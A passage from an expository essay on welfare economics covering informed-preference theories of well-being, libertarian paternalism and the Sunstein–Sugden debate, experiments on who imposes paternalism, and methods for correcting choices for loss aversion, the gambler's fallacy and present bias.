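- The ranking would have some authority for the actual person.

The philosopher Connie Rosati disputes the claim about appreciation. Norlin (1995), reviewing *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates her argument with ice cream. Choosing licorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could appreciate both from the inside would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality from which to prefer either.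 Railton accepts that information can change the person who receives it, but he treats this as a measurement problem and notes that asking people what they want can also change their answers. Norlin concludes that Rosati shows the adviser to be very hard, but not impossible, to imagine.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* examines the claim about a single ranking and concludes that the approach is unworkable. The writer Gwern outlines the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If some things about a life can be learned only by living it, the adviser has to sample the lives. An adviser who samples them one after another has memories that the actual person would not have, and so may not experience the same life. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, the verdicts may contradict one another.

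Gwern answers that the argument requires an adviser who never errs, and that no method of judging lives could meet that standard. One reader of the outline suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. Railton likewise allows that several lives might be equally good. His hope for a definite answer depends on people who learn the facts piece by piece ending up with the same desires whatever the order, which he calls a big "if". The Amsterdam office workers who ordered fruit and then took chocolate give some reason for doubt, because their ranking changed even though they had little to learn about either snack.

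Even a single ranking might not matter to the actual person. Rosati's adviser needs empathy to understand how it hurts friends to hear their faults listed. But a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order what a chocolate-loving self would enjoy. Harsanyi addresses a similar difficulty, the philosopher James Griffin's example of a man who would love caviar if he trained his palate. It would be silly to serve him caviar now. Harsanyi replies that the man's informed preference is for caviar with a trained palate, and that he doesn't like it without one. Railton's design also helps, since A+ must consider what would suit A. A may still not listen, and Norlin regards whether A will as an empirical question.

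Rosati also argues that these accounts tie people to their current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to become. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are part of a person's motives.

David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should correct those desires at all. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone carefully testing which ice cream they like best would cleanse their palate between flavours, even though only their own liking makes a flavour their favourite.

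Sobel's answer works, but it justifies requiring only the information that bears on the option at hand, not knowledge of every possible life. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything a person is capable of knowing, which would avoid much of Rosati's attack. Ron needs to know about two drugs, so an analyst can correct his preference without first deciding whether an omniscient Ron is possible.

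### Preferences as evidence

Daniel Hausman, who has also defended purification against its critics, argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that well-being does not consist in satisfying preferences, however well informed they are. Because a preference ranks options all things considered, it reflects duties and other people's interests as well as the person's own. A mother who gives up her career to care for a sick child may know exactly what she will lose, get what she prefers, and still be worse off.

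Even preferences that people form with their own good in mind can be mistaken, because they rest on judgments about what would be good for them. On Hausman's view, preferences are evidence of well-being when people are self-interested, well informed and free from distortions of judgment. Checking that these conditions hold is then like checking the battery in Enoch's watch, which makes sense because the watch measures something other than itself.

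In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng thinks that welfare ultimately consists in happiness, and that Harsanyi's own reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences lead to this conclusion. Harsanyi disagrees, because people want real achievements and real friends and would not settle for an illusion that felt the same. Hausman can use preferences as evidence of welfare without settling this dispute. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) argues that informed-preference theories are more plausible than their critics allow, but grants that they face significant conceptual and practical challenges.

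The evidential view is useful for policy because it lets an economist discount a preference without inventing a better one to replace it. An economist can treat Jayamma's acceptance of her wages as weak evidence that they were good for her, and consider her health and income too, without knowing what she would have wanted in another life. But it is hard to say when a preference is distorted without relying on some view of what is good for people. Hausman thinks everyday knowledge is often enough. It is enough in the pneumonia case, but it is less clear that an economist can use it to work out how much a mug is worth to the student who owns it.

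## Libertarian paternalism: steering people toward what they would judge better

Libertarian paternalism is the view that planners should steer people toward what is better for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler argued for it using the example of a cafeteria, where customers tend to take more of whatever food comes first. The manager has to put the food in some order, even without knowing what customers value. Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) made the idea popular. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without forbidding any of them or much changing what they cost.

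### The cafeteria argument

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine a director who has noticed her customers' habit. She can arrange the food to make them as well off as possible, arrange it at random, arrange it to make them as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Hardly anyone would defend the random or the malicious layout. Opponents of paternalism favour the last option, but Sunstein and Thaler think it is often unavailable. With the standard they adopted in *Nudge*, the argument runs:

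1. The layout affects what customers choose.
2. The director cannot avoid choosing some layout.
3. Where the layout determines what customers choose, they have no earlier preference for her to defer to.
4. A layout chosen for the customers' good is better than one chosen at random or to harm them.
5. So she should choose the layout that makes customers better off, "as judged by themselves", and leave every dish within reach.

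Retirement saving provides good evidence for the first premise. Sunstein and Thaler report that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that initial participation in an American savings plan rose from 49 to 86 percent when the employer enrolled new employees unless they opted out. Most of these employees also kept the default contribution rate of 3 percent, which fewer than 1 percent of people hired earlier had chosen.

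The second premise is true but proves less than it seems to. Sunstein and Thaler define a policy as paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that makes them better off. But when they call paternalism inevitable, they mean only that any layout will affect behaviour. A director who arranges the dishes alphabetically, or puts the most profitable ones first, influences her customers without trying to make them better off. An essay in Cato Unbound, a libertarian online magazine, objects that calling paternalism inevitable is itself a way of framing the issue. This is fair, but it doesn't refute the fourth premise. If the director is going to influence people anyway, she needs a reason not to do it for their benefit.

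An employer might try to avoid steering employees by requiring each of them to say yes or no to the savings plan. Sunstein and Thaler answer that many employees would rather not choose, so forcing them to also overrides a preference. In the studies they cite, forced choice produced more participation than an opt-in rule and less than automatic enrolment.

### Better off by what standard?

The third premise is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. If the order of the food determines whether customers want fruit or cake, they have no independent ranking of the two by which to judge the layouts. Sunstein and Thaler write that in such a case customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". Yet in the same article they describe inferior decisions as decisions that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. This assumes that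 there is something such people would choose.

The director could ignore the customers' own judgment and consult a dietitian. That would fit Thaler and Sunstein's shorter article, *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), in which they want planners to measure "better off" "as objectively as possible". Consulting a dietitian is consistent with the third premise, but it is hard to reconcile with their promise five years later to go by people's own judgments.

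A more charitable reading limits the third premise. Someone may have no settled preference between fruit and cake but still want to avoid diabetes. Sunstein and Thaler say that preferences are missing only within a range, since no default would make ordinary workers content to save 99 percent of their income. Within that range, the director could appeal to the customers' wish to be healthy. This works if health is all that matters to the choice. But a customer who wants both health and cake has to weigh one against the other, and the layout may affect how she weighs them.

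Sunstein and Thaler suggest three substitutes for planners who cannot measure welfare directly. They can choose the arrangement that most people would pick if they had to say, require everybody to choose, or adopt the default that the fewest people opt out of. They admit that the majority's choice is no guide if it depends on the starting point. Counting opt-outs has a similar weakness, as one of their own examples shows. New Jersey's default was cheap car insurance with no right to sue, and about 20 percent of drivers paid more to acquire the right. Pennsylvania's default included the right at a higher price, and 75 percent kept it. The opt-out rule slightly favours New Jersey's default, which about 20 percent of drivers left, compared with 25 percent in Pennsylvania. But the more natural conclusion is that most drivers in both states kept whatever they started with.

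### Asymmetric paternalism

In *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), the economist Colin Camerer and four co-authors proposed a different way to limit paternalism. A policy is asymmetrically paternalistic if it helps people who make mistakes while costing fully rational people little or nothing. Suppose a share p of customers make a mistake, a policy gains each of them B, and it costs each of the others C. Ignoring the cost of running it, the policy does more good than harm when

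pB > (1 − p)C.

If 10 customers in 100 would each gain $50 and the other 90 would each lose $1, the policy brings customers $500 in gains and costs them $90. If the other 90 would each lose $6, it costs them $540 and is no longer worthwhile.

This test concerns who is burdened by a policy, whereas the definition of a nudge concerns the method. Policies often satisfy both, but Sunstein and Thaler note that libertarian paternalism need not be asymmetric. They also discuss moving desserts to a separate counter, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. This may please people who struggle to resist dessert, but it inconveniences everyone who wants one and wouldn't regret eating it.

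Coercion, which removes an option or attaches a serious penalty to it, can also be asymmetric. If a regulator banned the more expensive of two otherwise identical electricity tariffs, customers would have one fewer option, but careful customers would lose nothing of value. A legal right to cancel a purchase within a few days is a milder case. It compels sellers to accept returns, gives impulsive buyers a chance to reconsider, and barely affects buyers who had already made up their minds.

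### Sunstein and Sugden on "as judged by themselves"

To apply the asymmetric test, a planner still has to know who is making a mistake. The economist Robert Sugden argues that *Nudge* switches between two ways of deciding this. Sometimes a mistake is one that people admit to, such as giving in to a temptation they wish they could resist. Sugden accepts this version of the test as coherent but doubts that it covers many cases. At other times, a mistake is any choice that differs from what people would choose if they had full information and made no errors. This covers far more cases, but it requires the planner to work out preferences that people may never have expressed.

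Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies by sorting the cases into three groups.

| Case | What happens | Does the test give an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear earlier preference | Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and his doctor sends him reminders | Yes |
| Acknowledged lack of self-control | Ted wants to stop smoking, and graphic images on the packet help him quit | Yes |
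| Preference that depends on the nudge | Mary is happy with a basic health plan if it is the default, and equally happy with an expensive one if that is the default | No single answer |

Nobody objects to Luke's reminders. Sunstein compares such nudges to a GPS device, which is paternalistic about means because it is supposed to find a better route than the driver would, but the driver still chooses the destination. Sugden thinks this use of "paternalistic" is too broad, because it would also cover car mechanics and chefs, whose expert help people hire voluntarily.

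Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people resemble Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, whether they had any issue of self-control. Seventy percent agreed (55 percent "somewhat" and 15 percent "strongly"), and 22 percent disagreed. Sugden points out that the question asked about any problem, large or small, in any part of life. It also began with "Many people believe", a well-known way to nudge people into agreeing.

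Sugden would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a "panic button" that locked gamblers out for a fixed period, and about 3,000 accounts were locked each week, roughly one user in 900. Over a year, that could amount to almost 6 percent of users if nobody used the button twice, so the weekly figure does not show that the problem is rare. It also misses gamblers who want to stop but cannot bring themselves to press the button.

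The disagreement about Mary matters more for the theory. Whichever plan she starts with, she will say she is better off with it. Sunstein concedes that her judgment cannot be used to select the default. He would instead inquire directly into her welfare or look at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. He thinks the test still rules out some nudges. If an employer put salads at the front of the cafeteria and a customer disliked the salad she ended up with, that nudge would fail the test.

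Sugden doubts that even this contentment is reliable. Another of Sunstein's characters, Thomas, is unsure about an operation and agrees to it after his doctor emphasises what he might lose by refusing. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be happy with his decision. But if Thomas reads a website that emphasises the risks just before surgery, he may wish he had refused. His judgment of what makes him better off depends on the frame, so it cannot determine which frame his doctor should use. Sugden concludes that Sunstein needs a latent preference to determine this, and he rejects the idea of an inner rational agent who would have to hold it.

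Sugden is right about Thomas, and Sunstein largely concedes the point by appealing to a direct inquiry into welfare. In a draft of the reply, Sunstein wrote that the "lodestar" is welfare and that people's own judgments are a "good (if imperfect)" way to test whether a nudge improves it. The version that Sugden quotes calls them "excellent". In both versions, Sunstein's test uses the judgments as evidence of welfare, as Hausman uses preferences, so a planner with better evidence could overrule them. Sunstein has since said this more openly. He now proposes a presumption in favour of the choices people make when they are informed and free of bias, but considerations of welfare can defeat it.

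### Control over one's own evaluations

A nudge leaves every option open, but respecting a person's autonomy may require more than that. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch argue in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that autonomy also includes control over one's own evaluations and deliberation. Persuading people with reasons leaves them that control, but exploiting their inertia, or their tendency to take the first dish, gets the result without engaging their judgment, so the choice partly reflects the planner's tactics.

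Sunstein and Thaler grant that autonomy matters in its own right, but say it would be "fanatical" to let it override every consideration of welfare in cases like these. They think the right to opt out respects autonomy enough. That is a good answer to someone who fears a ban, but Hausman and Welch are concerned with how people reach a decision, and the right to opt out doesn't settle that. Sunstein and Thaler's better reply is that people's choices will depend on the arrangement however it comes about, so leaving the layout to chance would not give customers any more control over their deliberation. Deliberate influence still differs from accidental influence because it gives someone power over the customers.

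The objection's weight depends on the nudge. Calorie labels give diners information to reason with and may increase their control, while a default that works because people never get round to changing it does neither. An employer can reduce the problem by telling employees what the default is and why it is there.

### What planners would have to know

In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that planners cannot know enough to correct people's choices. In *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism*, Whitman and Rizzo (2021) defend the book against its critics and accuse behavioural economists of resolving conflicts between a person's choices in favour of the more socially approved one, usually the more patient one, though the conflict does not show which choice is better.

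Whitman and Rizzo also deny that a rational person needs a complete ranking. Someone may rank pizza, hamburgers and spaghetti in a circle, yet prefer all three to sushi. Sorting out the circle may not be worth the trouble. A critic, Till Grüne-Yanoff, worries that on this view nobody could ever count as making a mistake. Whitman and Rizzo answer that they are agnostic about whether what people do is best for them. They claim only that observed inconsistencies are poor proof of error, because choices are much easier to observe than the reasons behind them.

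Even where a bias is real, a planner has to know how large it is in each person and how it interacts with other biases. Suppose a worker would save 10 percent of her pay if she made no mistakes. Impatience lowers this by 4 points and an exaggerated fear of poverty in old age raises it by 3, so she saves 9 percent. A planner who knows only about the impatience and raises her saving by 4 points takes it to 13 percent, which is 3 points from her own target instead of 1. A colleague with the fear but not the impatience would already be saving too much, and the same policy would increase the excess.

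Sunstein and Thaler reply that planners and choosers are both fallible, and that nobody can settle the comparison between them in the abstract. In some cases planners need very little knowledge. When a change in tax law let employees pay for parking out of untaxed income, the University of Chicago made this the default without having to measure anyone's biases. Parking cost up to $1,200 a year, and it is hard to think of an employee who would rather pay for it out of taxed income.

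Retirement saving is a harder case because people differ in how much they need and when they need it. Sunstein and Thaler regard the right to opt out as a safeguard against planners' errors, and it does protect people who pay attention. But if a default works mainly through inertia, many of the people it harms will also fail to opt out, and the planner may mistake their inaction for approval.

### Whether nudges lead to bans

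Critics also fear that people who accept nudges will go on to accept bans. The essay in Cato Unbound gives the example of smoking bans, which seemed a reasonable compromise on aeroplanes, then spread to bars and restaurants, and went further still in some cities. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because smoke also harms bystanders, so governments can restrict smoking in public without being paternalistic.

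Sunstein and Thaler have three replies to the slippery-slope objection. Planners have to take the first steps anyway, because they must choose some default. The right to opt out makes the slope less steep. And anyone who fears that officials will be unable to stop is admitting that officials have a self-control problem, in which case other people probably have one too. The third reply is a debating point. The second is more substantial, but Sunstein and Thaler do not treat the right to opt out as absolute. They allow that planners should sometimes impose significant burdens on people who refuse the recommended option, or even take the choice away, if refusing is demonstrably bad for the chooser. The premise that people make mistakes does not by itself favour nudges over bans, because the choice between them depends on how harmful the mistakes are, how sure the planner is, and how much freedom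 of choice matters.

### Who wants to correct whom?

Voters, managers and minor officials make many paternalistic decisions, and they may not ask what the other person would judge better. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested this with 303 participants in a laboratory in Cologne. Each participant acted as a "choice architect" and decided which of three payment plans would be open to a later participant, the chooser. Plans that paid more immediately paid less in total. One of the menus, with the share of architects who removed each plan, was:

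| Plan | Today | In six months | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 5.3% |
| Middle | €2 | €9 | 14.5% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | 31.4% |

The architects gained nothing by removing a plan, and they could have sent the chooser advice instead. Removing a plan could not spare the chooser temptation either, because choosers ranked all three plans without knowing which were available. Still, about 45 percent of the architects consistently enforced a minimum level of patience in at least one menu, while 38 percent never removed a plan. In 65 percent of the cases where architects restricted a menu, they said the smaller menu was better for the chooser.

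Behavioural economists often justify such restrictions by present bias, an excessive pull toward immediate rewards. When Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week, no plan offered immediate money, so architects trying to correct this bias should have intervened less. The architects intervened about as often as before, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience in general.

The architects paid some attention to what choosers said about themselves. They were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and often regretted their decisions than with people who were impatient and happy about it. But they also relied on their own ideals. More patient architects imposed more patience on others, and architects tended to overestimate how closely other people's choices resembled their own. Similarly, architects who drank less were more likely to support a higher alcohol tax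 in another jurisdiction.

The architects in Cologne mostly had to guess what a chooser wanted. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) instead told participants, called spectators, what the chooser would want if informed. They ran two experiments with the general population of the United States. Each spectator learned about a person about to choose between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The person had the odds wrong and was going to take the gamble, but would prefer the $4 if they knew the true odds. Some spectators could give the person the $4 (a hard intervention). Others could tell the person the true odds and let them choose (a soft intervention).

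Among 8,004 spectators in the first experiment, about a third made the hard intervention and more than 85 percent made the soft one. Whether the person had miscalculated the odds or received wrong information made little difference. Republicans and other spectators behaved much alike.

The second experiment, with 6,033 spectators, added a group who had to assign either the $4 or the gamble, with no way to leave the choice to the person. The results were:

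- 35.4 percent imposed the $4 when they could have left the person free to choose.
- 69.8 percent assigned the $4 when they had to assign something.
- 82.5 percent gave the correct odds when they could.

Bartling and colleagues use these figures to estimate that 34.4 percent of spectators (69.8 minus 35.4) are libertarian paternalists, who think the $4 is better for the person but won't impose it. Another 52.9 percent are welfarists, who intervene whenever they think the outcome is better. They consist of the 35.4 percent who would impose the $4 and the 17.5 percent who would not even correct the odds, apparently because they think the gamble is better for the person. The remaining 12.7 percent fit neither type. These estimates depend on the model, because each spectator made only one of the three choices.

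Support for soft intervention may not extend to every nudge. The spectators who intervened softly gave somebody accurate information, which Hausman and Welch would have no reason to oppose. A default that works through inertia might have been less popular. Spectators in the experiment also knew exactly what the person would want, so they did not face the knowledge problem. Even so, 30.2 percent of those who had to assign an outcome assigned the gamble, knowing that the person would have preferred the $4. They may have thought the gamble was the better deal because it pays $5 on average.

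## Purification by modelling the mistake and removing it

Economists are seldom told what a person would have wanted without a mistake, as the spectators in the $4 experiment were, and usually have to infer it from choices that include the mistake. One method is to model how the mistake comes about and then take it out:

1. Assume that the person has a stable latent preference, usually written as a utility function.
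2. Model how psychology distorts that preference on its way to becoming a choice, with one or more numbers for the strength of the distortion.
3. Estimate the utility function and the distortion from the person's choices.
4. Keep the utility function, set the distortion to zero, and calculate what the person would then have chosen.

Bernheim calls this approach behavioral revealed preference. Economists who use it can treat the latent preference as a summary of the judgments a person makes when choosing, so they need not believe that anyone has a ready-made ranking. But they must take a position on what people care about, whether a person has one set of preferences or several that conflict, and how judgments turn into decisions.

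### Menus and frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write c(A, f) for the option that a person chooses from menu A in frame f. For example, A might be a list of health plans, and f might be the plan that the employer has made the default. In standard theory, the choice depends on A alone.

One of their examples is a simple model of attachment to the default. A person gets utility u(x) from each option x, and the default d has a bonus b(d) on top. The person keeps the default if

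u(d) + b(d) ≥ u(a) for every other option a on the menu,

and otherwise takes the option with the highest u. Suppose a basic plan has a utility of 5, a generous plan has a utility of 7, and the bonus is 3. Employees who start with the basic plan keep it, because 5 + 3 is more than 7, and those who start with the generous plan keep that. With the bonus set to zero, the generous plan wins in both frames. An economist who trusted this model would have an answer for Sunstein's Mary, who was equally happy with whichever plan she was given.

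The economist could estimate the bonus. In Salant and Rubinstein's model, people whose default is no longer on the menu choose by u alone. So the choices of employees whose old plan has closed reveal u, and comparing them with the choices of employees who could have kept theirs reveals b. But this doesn't show that b is a distortion. If b stands for the trouble of finding a new doctor, it is a real reason not to switch, and Mary may be right to keep her plan.

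Salant and Rubinstein warn about this with the example of a matchmaker who picks a man from a set A for a woman f. The choice rightly varies with f, because a match with a different woman is a different outcome. The notation fits this case as well as the default, so the economist still has to judge which features are frames.

Suppose Norman cares about what he eats for lunch, about ordering it himself, and about when he orders it. A planner then cannot learn from his choices which lunch to order for him, because a lunch that somebody else orders was never one of his options. Bernheim therefore advises assuming that people don't care about the circumstances of choosing except as these affect what they get. Without some such assumption, the planner has no basis for choosing, though Erna and the last apple show that the assumption is sometimes false.

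### Correcting the value of a health state

Health economists were among the first to turn the method into a formula. Health services that decide which treatments to fund need a number for how bad each condition is, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. In the probability equivalence method, an interviewer asks a patient to choose between living with a condition for certain and a gamble with probability p of full health and 1 − p of death. The interviewer looks for the p at which the patient is indifferent. Under expected utility, the value u of the condition is then

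u = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

A patient who is indifferent at p = 0.90 values the condition at 0.90.

The interviewer can also reverse the question, fixing the gamble and asking which guaranteed health state would be just as good. If patients followed expected utility, the two methods would agree. Sugden (2022) writes in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that when patients match a gamble to a health state and are then asked to match a health state to that gamble, they usually name a better state than the one they started with.

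Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) attribute the discrepancy to two effects from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. Loss aversion means people are more sensitive to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Probability weighting means they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

Sugden illustrates loss aversion with a competition winner who can take €100 or an even chance of €250 or nothing. If the winner thinks of both prizes as gains, the gamble looks better, since it is worth €125 on average. But a winner who already thinks of the €100 as theirs sees an even chance of gaining €150 or losing €100. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the gamble feels like

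0.5 × 150 − 2.25 × 0.5 × 100 = −37.5,

and the winner keeps the €100.

Bleichrodt and his co-authors think that patients do something similar in the probability equivalence method. The certain health state stays fixed while the probability changes, so patients take it as their starting point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − u, and death is a loss of u. At the point of indifference the two balance:

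w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u.

Here w⁺(p) is the weight that the patient gives to the probability of the gain, w⁻(1 − p) is the weight given to the probability of the loss, and λ is the strength of loss aversion. Solving for u gives the corrected value:

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p)].

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, state this formula and take their weighting function from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper:

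w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

The number γ sets how uneven the weighting is, and γ = 1 means that people take probabilities at face value. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were γ = 0.61 for gains, γ = 0.69 for losses and λ = 2.25. For the patient who is indifferent at 0.90, these give w⁺(0.90) = 0.712 and w⁻(0.10) = 0.170, and so

u = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65.

The same calculation for other answers gives:

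| Patient is indifferent at p = | Value under expected utility | Corrected for loss aversion only | Corrected for both effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

These are large corrections. Medical analysts commonly assume that the value of a health state is proportional to how long it lasts. On that assumption, the correction lowers the value of 10 years with the patient's condition from 9 years of full health to 6.5. The gain from a cure rises from the equivalent of 1 healthy year to 3.5, so at the same price the cure would look three and a half times as cost-effective.

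In their own experiment, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker found that their corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods. This is good evidence that loss aversion and probability weighting cause the discrepancy. Sugden points out that one can conclude from this that the corrected figure is the patient's true utility only if one has defined true utility as what remains when these effects are removed. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker acknowledge in their 2001 paper that there is no gold standard to check against.

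The later study, with 65 economics students in Murcia, compared five ways of eliciting utilities. Prospect theory fitted the answers best overall, but its advantage came from questions in which one option was certain. When both options were risky, expected utility did just as well. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that this may be because their students overweighted small probabilities less than people in most earlier studies. If so, parameters estimated from one group may not suit another. The 0.65 depends on median estimates from other people. If a patient isn't loss averse and takes probabilities at face value, an answer of 0.90 is already correct, and the formula would wrongly lower it to 0.65.

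### What to keep and what to remove

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker write of biases and true preferences, but they attribute the biases to the measuring instrument rather than to irrational patients. They say that an interviewer would ideally ask patients to reconsider their inconsistent answers, and that the formula is a substitute for when this is impossible.

Sugden thinks this leaves two ways to read the correction. On the debiasing reading, 0.65 is an estimate of what the patient really thinks. On the other, which he calls regularisation, it is a number that a health service constructs so that its own decisions will be consistent. A public body has to justify its spending to citizens, so it has reason to follow expected utility. Patients have no such duty and may take each question as it comes. (Whether they would accept expected utility after thinking it over is a matter for experiment.)

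Sugden prefers the regularisation reading and describes the general procedure behind it. The planner fits a descriptive model to people's choices, keeps the core parameters as estimated, and resets the others to a neutral value. In the health case, the planner keeps the utility function and sets λ and both values of γ to 1, which turns prospect theory into expected utility. Anyone whose choices already fit expected utility keeps the same preferences.

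The corrected preference depends on which parameters are treated as core. In Tversky and Kahneman's own version of the theory, the value of a gain of x is x^α, with α below 1 because each extra euro makes less impression than the last. If α is a bias too, the planner should also reset it to 1. The competition winner's corrected preference is then for the gamble, since only the average payoff matters. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker put this kind of curvature into the utility function, which the correction leaves unchanged, so a cautious winner may still prefer the €100. They chose this version partly because it connects easily with expected utility. That is a sensible reason if a health service needs a workable index, but it doesn't help establish what the winner truly wants.

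The regularisation reading is easier to defend, but it justifies less. A health service can use 0.65 in its budget because it needs consistent numbers, without claiming that anybody made a mistake. That need would be a poor justification for a doctor who used the same figure to steer a patient towards a risky operation. Sugden doesn't rule out such steering, but he thinks planners who do it should admit to being paternalistic rather than claim to be correcting errors.

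### Mistaken beliefs and the gambler's fallacy

The case for debiasing is stronger when the mistake concerns a fact. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose inferring people's beliefs from their bets, comparing those beliefs with the true probabilities, and using any mistakes this reveals to interpret people's other choices.

Their main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads a fair coin is "due" to land tails. To measure a gambler's belief, an experimenter asks her to name a cutoff q between 0 and 1 and then draws a random number r from the same range. If r is below q, she wins $1 with probability 1 − r should the coin land tails. Otherwise she wins $1 with probability r should it land heads. If she believes that tails has probability π, a bet on tails gives her a better chance of winning when

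π(1 − r) > (1 − π)r, which simplifies to π > r.

So her best cutoff is q = π, and by naming it she reveals her belief. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone who names 0.50 before seeing any flips, 0.55 after six heads and 0.45 after six tails.

One could suppose that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, which would explain this pattern without any mistake on her part. Kőszegi and Rabin think this explanation is silly, and it also doesn't help predict anything else she does. If she values money equally however the coin lands, she has a false belief.

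Economists can then correct for it. Kőszegi and Rabin's character Fiona values money by its square root and falls for the fallacy. Suppose that after six heads she has to choose between two bets on the next flip:

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Value with Fiona's odds (0.45 heads, 0.55 tails) | Value with the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $144 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| B | $100 | $441 | 16.05 | 15.5 |

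Fiona takes B. An economist who keeps her square roots but replaces her odds with the true ones concludes that A is better for her. This correction leaves her attitude to risk unchanged and replaces only her false belief.

Recognising the mistake can also reveal preferences that a person's choices would otherwise hide. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who has just seen a coin land heads three times. She chooses a gamble that gives her 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails over one that gives her 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. After three tails, she would accept 4 fruits instead of 5 to get the oranges on heads. This looks like a strange taste for small quantities until one knows that she commits the gambler's fallacy and expects the coin to switch sides. She is giving up fruit to get oranges on the side she thinks more likely,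 so she must like oranges better.

The correction can even justify overruling her choice of menu. Suppose she can choose to bet on either the coin that has just landed heads three times or a new coin. The fallacy would lead her to make a bad bet on the old coin, while she would make a good bet on the new one at slightly lower stakes. She would do better with the new coin, but she may well pick the old one because the stakes are higher and she thinks she can predict it.

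Kőszegi and Rabin extend the method to beliefs about one's own future behaviour. They imagine asking a diner to bet on whether she will later order a starter or a main course. She bets on the starter while she is full, but if she is hungry when she orders, she chooses the main course and loses the bet. Unlike the Amsterdam snack experiment, the bet shows whether she predicted her own behaviour correctly. To say which meal was better for her, an economist still has to assume that hungry people are good judges of what to eat when hungry. That kind of assumption is reasonable for diners but harder to accept for addicts. In an experiment that Kőszegi and Rabin cite, heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute, and those who were craving at the time offered more than those who weren't. Kőszegi and Rabin take this as evidence that addicts without a craving underestimate how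 strong the next one will be. It would be odd to conclude from this that the craving addicts were better judges of whether to take the drug at all.

### Present bias and the long-run view

Economists often apply the same recipe to impatience, where there is no true probability to check against. The usual model, which the economist David Laibson popularised in 1997, has a person value a stream of present and future satisfactions u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on as

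U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The number δ is an ordinary discount for delay, the same for each period of waiting. The number β, between 0 and 1, is an extra discount on everything that happens later. When β is below 1, people make plans and then abandon them.

Suppose a consultant can spend a Saturday with her family, which is worth 6 to her on the day, or work that day for a later reward worth 8. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1. A month ahead, both options are in the future, so she compares 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 with 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and plans to work. When Saturday comes, she no longer discounts the time with her family, so it is worth 6, while the reward is still worth 5.6. She therefore spends the day with her family.

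Economists usually call this pattern present bias and treat β as the distortion. They set β to 1 and measure welfare by the remaining preferences, a standard called the long-run criterion. By this standard, the consultant should have worked, because 8 is more than 6.

Bernheim objects that nothing in the model shows that β is a mistake. One could equally hold that people are happiest when they live in the moment and over-intellectualise when they plan ahead. On that view, the consultant's plan was the mistake, and she corrected it on the day. Both accounts fit her behaviour exactly. Bernheim adds that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people near death tend to regret having worked too much and seen too little of their families. He wonders whether economists who favour the long-run criterion are just successful workaholics who think everyone should be more like them.

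Deathbed regrets don't prove the opposite view. Someone looking back has already spent the money and may forget how much the family needed it. But Bernheim only has to show that the long-run criterion needs an argument, and for most choices its defenders have not given one. They tend to cite addiction. Bernheim agrees that addiction is harmful, but he does so because of specific evidence about what drugs do to the brain, which doesn't apply to a consultant who would rather be at home.

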